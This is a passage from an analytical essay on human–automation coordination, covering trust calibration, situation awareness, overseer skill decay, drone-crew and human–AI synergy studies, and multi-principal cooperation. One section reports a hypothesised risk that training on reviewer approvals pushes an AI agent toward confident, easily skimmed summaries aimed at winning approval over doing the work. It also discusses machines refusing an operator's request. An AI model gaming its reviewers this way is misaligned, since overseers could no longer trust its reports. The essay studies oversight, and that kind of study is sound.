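John Lee and Katrina See set out the trust account in an influential 2004 review, arguing that an operator's trust should match what the machine can do. Operators who trust it too much accept its mistakes, and those who trust it too little waste its help. The account predicts that two people with the same machine, goal and controls will get different results if one is better at judging when to rely on the machine. It also predicts that people will improve once they can see how often the machine is right, even if they gain no new way to direct it.

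One group of experiments in the 2024 analysis used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate at each. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people reached 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to believe the AI.

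People may be able to learn this if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same collection of studies and found tentative evidence of better results in those that gave participants such feedback. When the AI explained its advice, combinations tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone if participants also received feedback, and worse than the better of the two if they did not. The trust account would predict this, since explanations are most useful to people who have learned which ones to believe.

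In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) examined how much worse people can do when they misjudge whether to rely on an AI. They re-analysed data from 1,621 people, some of whom had received an AI's advice with explanations but could not reply to the AI. Those who received advice achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain they could have made if they had always known whether to use their own answer or the AI's. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

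Defenders of the coordination account can reasonably reply that a machine's record shows how well it pursues its goal, not whether that goal is still right. If the waterworks controller had held its target perfectly for ten years, a technician whose trust matched that record would have had no warning that the target was wrong on the night of the crack. Lee and See's account partly addresses this because it bases trust on a machine's purpose and how it works, as well as its performance. An operator who asks whether the machine's purpose still fits the situation is already checking for a goal mismatch.

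### Awareness of the situation

Endsley's theory of situation awareness covers cases that goal coordination does not, including accidents with no automation. It also explains the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* more directly, because the autopilot had the right goal but the officers did not know where the ship was.

If awareness were the main difficulty, operators who understood what was happening should usually be able to correct it. The crash at Nagoya seems to contradict this, because the captain noticed the wrong mode within five seconds and the crew still could not get out of it. A defender of Endsley's account could reply that the captain did not know the stabilizer's position, so his awareness was incomplete. The last study of Magentic-UI provides a clearer counterexample. Three participants saw an assumption they disagreed with but had no way to change it, so more awareness would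 not have helped them.

Loss of situation awareness can also be too easy an explanation after an accident. Once investigators know that a crew missed a falling speed, they can always say the crew lost awareness, and they can just as easily say that coordination broke down. Either claim is more convincing with a separate measurement, such as pausing a simulation before anything has gone wrong and asking the pilot which mode is active.

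### Skill and attention that fade

Bainbridge argued that operators lose practice at work they may have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this argument to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who use agents have fewer occasions to gather evidence, question a conclusion or do the work themselves, and approving the agent's requests becomes a habit.

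This account predicts that an operator will catch fewer errors after months of supervising than at the start, even if the machine, the goals and the display all stay the same. But on the coordination account, an operator who keeps learning how the machine behaves might be expected to improve.

Planted errors could test which of these happens. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output as a safeguard and recording whether the reviewer catches them. An organisation could do this for a year to compare reviewers who regularly do the work unaided with reviewers who only supervise. Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, task rotation, and asking people to write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

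The evidence for a decline among people who supervise AI agents is still thin. One position paper on the subject draws on older automation research, studies of chatbots, early brain recordings from people writing essays with AI, and accounts by developers. A participant in the research by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". But participants also said they decided how closely to check the AI's output based on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, so some of what looks like fading attention may be deliberate. Experienced users of Claude Code let it approve more of its own actions but also interrupted it more often, which does not look like a simple decline.

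One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The second answer is weaker because some of those changes could make agents easier to supervise.

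Mitchell and colleagues also describe how fading attention could cause goal mismatch. A tired reviewer approves work because the summary is fluent. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review less likely. Over repeated rounds, the machine's goal could shift from doing the work properly towards getting it approved. They present this loop as a risk and do not show it happening. If it does happen, better controls would not be enough, because a reviewer would also need the time and skill to notice the change.

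### Changing the coordination but not the goal

A direct test would keep the machine's ability constant and change only how it works with people. Research on drone crews comes fairly close. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, studied 30 three-member crews who photographed targets with a simulated drone. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the drone and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by text. For each target, the navigator had to send information, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to confirm that the picture was good.

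In one group of crews, the pilot was a computer program built to imitate human thinking. In another, the pilot was a novice like the other two members. In the third, an experimenter was the pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
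| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The synthetic pilots' crews scored about as well overall as the novices' crews, and the difference in mission scores could be chance, but they were less efficient at each target. The synthetic pilot also flew worse than the novices. It seems capable of flying better, because the same program had averaged 889 over 120 earlier trial runs with simple software partners, well above the human average of 767. Its average dropped to 608 when its partners were people.

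This suggests that much of the trouble came from working with people rather than from flying. But the program also had difficulty with ordinary language, so Cooke and colleagues gave its crewmates message templates. In four missions, the program stopped interacting with its crewmates altogether. Understanding a message is both a capability and part of coordination, so the experiment cannot fully separate problems of capability from problems of coordination.

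The crews with an expert pilot scored 60 per cent higher than the novice crews. The script probably accounts for part of this, though the expert was also the better pilot. Every crew had the same goal from the beginning, so the result is evidence that passing on information at the right time matters, but not that different goals caused the other crews' problems.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with a synthetic pilot relied more on requesting information than on volunteering it. These crews did send fewer updates and repeat more requests, but they asked about one another's status only 5.5 times in the first mission, compared with 14.2 for novice crews. The novices' count fell to 7.4 by the last mission, while the count for crews with a synthetic pilot stayed near 6. Cooke and colleagues take this lack of change as a sign of immature coordination, but the count was already low and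 had little room to fall.

Later reviews describe similar problems in mixed teams. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* cites research in which crews with an artificial member communicated more rigidly and did worse when they met unexpected obstacles. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports lower situation awareness in mixed teams and attributes it to the artificial members' failure to anticipate what others needed. If that is right, poor coordination sometimes causes poor awareness, and it would be a mistake to make investigators choose between the two as explanations.

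*Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) compared two versions of an automated partner, one more willing to share staff than the other. Participants ran one simulated hospital while the agent ran another, and they could lend each other staff as patients arrived. When each loan had to be negotiated, people lent more to the more cooperative agent, and the two hospitals together treated more patients. When either side could give staff away without negotiating, people gave them to the more cooperative agent sooner.

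Chiou distinguishes coordination, or managing dependencies between tasks, from cooperation, or being willing to give something up for a shared goal. A theory based only on how reliably the agent scheduled patients would leave out cooperation. The trust account could still explain why people gave more to a partner that had helped them. Not all of the difference in joint scores came from people's behaviour, because an agent that withholds staff also lowers the score directly.

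In the main part of their study, Riedl and Weidmann asked whether some people are better than others at working with AI. They used data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old. People averaged 55.5 per cent alone. Working with GPT-4o raised their scores by about 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised them by about 16, although Llama alone scored only 39 per cent.

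Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability alone and with AI separately. The highest correlation they found between the two was *ρ* = 0.64. The share of the variation in ability with AI that ability alone cannot predict is then

1 − *ρ*² = 1 − 0.64² ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent.

At the upper end of the uncertainty range, where *ρ* = 0.79, the share is still 38 per cent. People whose messages showed a better understanding of what the AI knew did better with it, but no better alone. This understanding is close to what Klein and colleagues mean by common ground. However, Riedl and Weidmann count good judgement about whose answer to use as part of collaboration, so their result also supports the trust account. The questions had fixed answers, so nobody's goal could change during the conversation.

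### Tools or teammates

Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare machines to teammates at all. In *Roles for Agent Assistants in Field Science*, Clancey argues that machines can only assist, based partly on a study of biologists and a geologist working at a crater in the Canadian Arctic. Each scientist had separate research and adjusted it to benefit the others, whereas a machine has a job but no project of its own. He also objects to a colleague's database that listed robots as a kind of person.

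Clancey also examined about an hour and a half of radio conversation from an Apollo 17 moonwalk. The astronaut in Houston who spoke to the crew recorded sample numbers, watched the time, gave directions and reminded the crew where things were. Eugene Cernan asked Houston where to find new sample bags even though Harrison Schmitt was nearby and also knew. Clancey thought software could do much of this work without being a collaborator.

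Klein and colleagues kept the language of teamwork, but they expect that future machines might at best take part in a team as a young child does. They still think engineers can learn from how people coordinate without copying all of it, just as engineers learned from birds without building aeroplanes with flapping wings.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers tools that people control. He argues that a machine can be highly automated and still leave its user highly in control. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while its user decides what to photograph and when. By contrast, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a paper on a field experiment in a large organisation, points out that language models often act more like people than like ordinary tools.

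Much of design does not depend on which side is right. The Asiana pilots needed a clear sign that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed, whether it is seen as a tool or a teammate. Both sides can ask for visible goals, predictable behaviour and an easy way to redirect the machine.

The answer does affect who has authority. Teammates can refuse a request or insist on their own view of the goal. If the waterworks controller rejected a request to lower the tank because of the hospital's water pressure, the technician would be responsible for a result they no longer controlled. Shneiderman's position is stronger here, and it allows goal negotiation as long as the technician makes the final decision.

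Labels may also change how people behave. In an earlier experiment with 20 drone crews, Cooke and colleagues used human pilots throughout but told half the crews that their pilot was synthetic. Those crews rated the pilot more highly and were more willing to work with the same pilot again. They also gave more suggestions (696 compared with 511), though this difference could be due to chance. The label's effect is hard to judge because 90 per cent of the people told that their pilot was synthetic later said they had suspected the pilot was human.

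### One person's goals or several people's

In the cases discussed so far, one operator has the final say. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls this vertical coordination. There is one clear principal, the person whose wishes take priority, and the problem is to get the machine to serve that person. In horizontal coordination, there are several principals, and all their preferences count.

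In one example from traffic, a car needs to cross several busy lanes, and another car will make room only if the first will keep moving and not stay in its lane. The problem would remain even if each car understood its own passenger perfectly. The cars need a way to make credible promises to each other. Other horizontal problems need bargaining, or rules that apply to everyone.

Dafoe and colleagues say that research on human-machine interaction concentrates on control and gives less attention to bargaining, trust and commitment. This matters for the claim about goal coordination because horizontal problems have no single correct goal to give the machine. If a hospital's safety director and finance director each insist on one of the sepsis program's two incompatible goals, a better display will show them the conflict but not resolve it. An AI agent that books a room for its operator may face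 the same problem when it deals with another person's agent.

### If the machine wanted what the operator wants

Dafoe and colleagues say that a machine and its principal have pure common interest when the machine fully shares the principal's preferences, meaning that whatever is better for one is better for the other. They would have nothing to bargain over, but they could still fail. In Hanabi, a common-interest card game that AI researchers study, all the players share one score. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the group can give only a limited number of hints. The players have the same goal, and the difficulty is in communicating what they know.

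The Apollo transcript has a small example between people. Houston asked Schmitt to open an instrument on the lunar rover and let it cool. He asked whether that meant turning it off, and by Clancey's count it took five statements, including a repetition by Cernan, before Schmitt was satisfied. Houston had given the purpose, which nobody disputed, but had left out a step.

Timing causes trouble as well, and a simple calculation shows why shared preferences would not remove it. Suppose the waterworks controller wants exactly what the technician wants, but can learn about events such as a crack only by asking whether anything has changed. Such events happen *n* times an hour on average, and each hour's delay in learning of one adds *h* minutes of work. The controller asks every *T* hours, and answering takes *c* minutes. An event waits *T*/2 hours on average before the next question, so the total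 cost in minutes per hour is

*nhT*/2 + *c*/*T*

This is smallest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*nh*))

If an event happens once in 50 hours, *n* is 0.02. With *h* = 50 and *c* = 2, the best interval is two hours, and the team loses 2 minutes in every hour, half from answering questions and half from acting on old information. Making the controller give more weight to the technician's wishes would change none of these numbers. A quicker way to answer that cut *c* to half a minute would halve the total loss to 1 minute an hour. A sensor that detected half of the events without asking would lower it to about 1.4 minutes.
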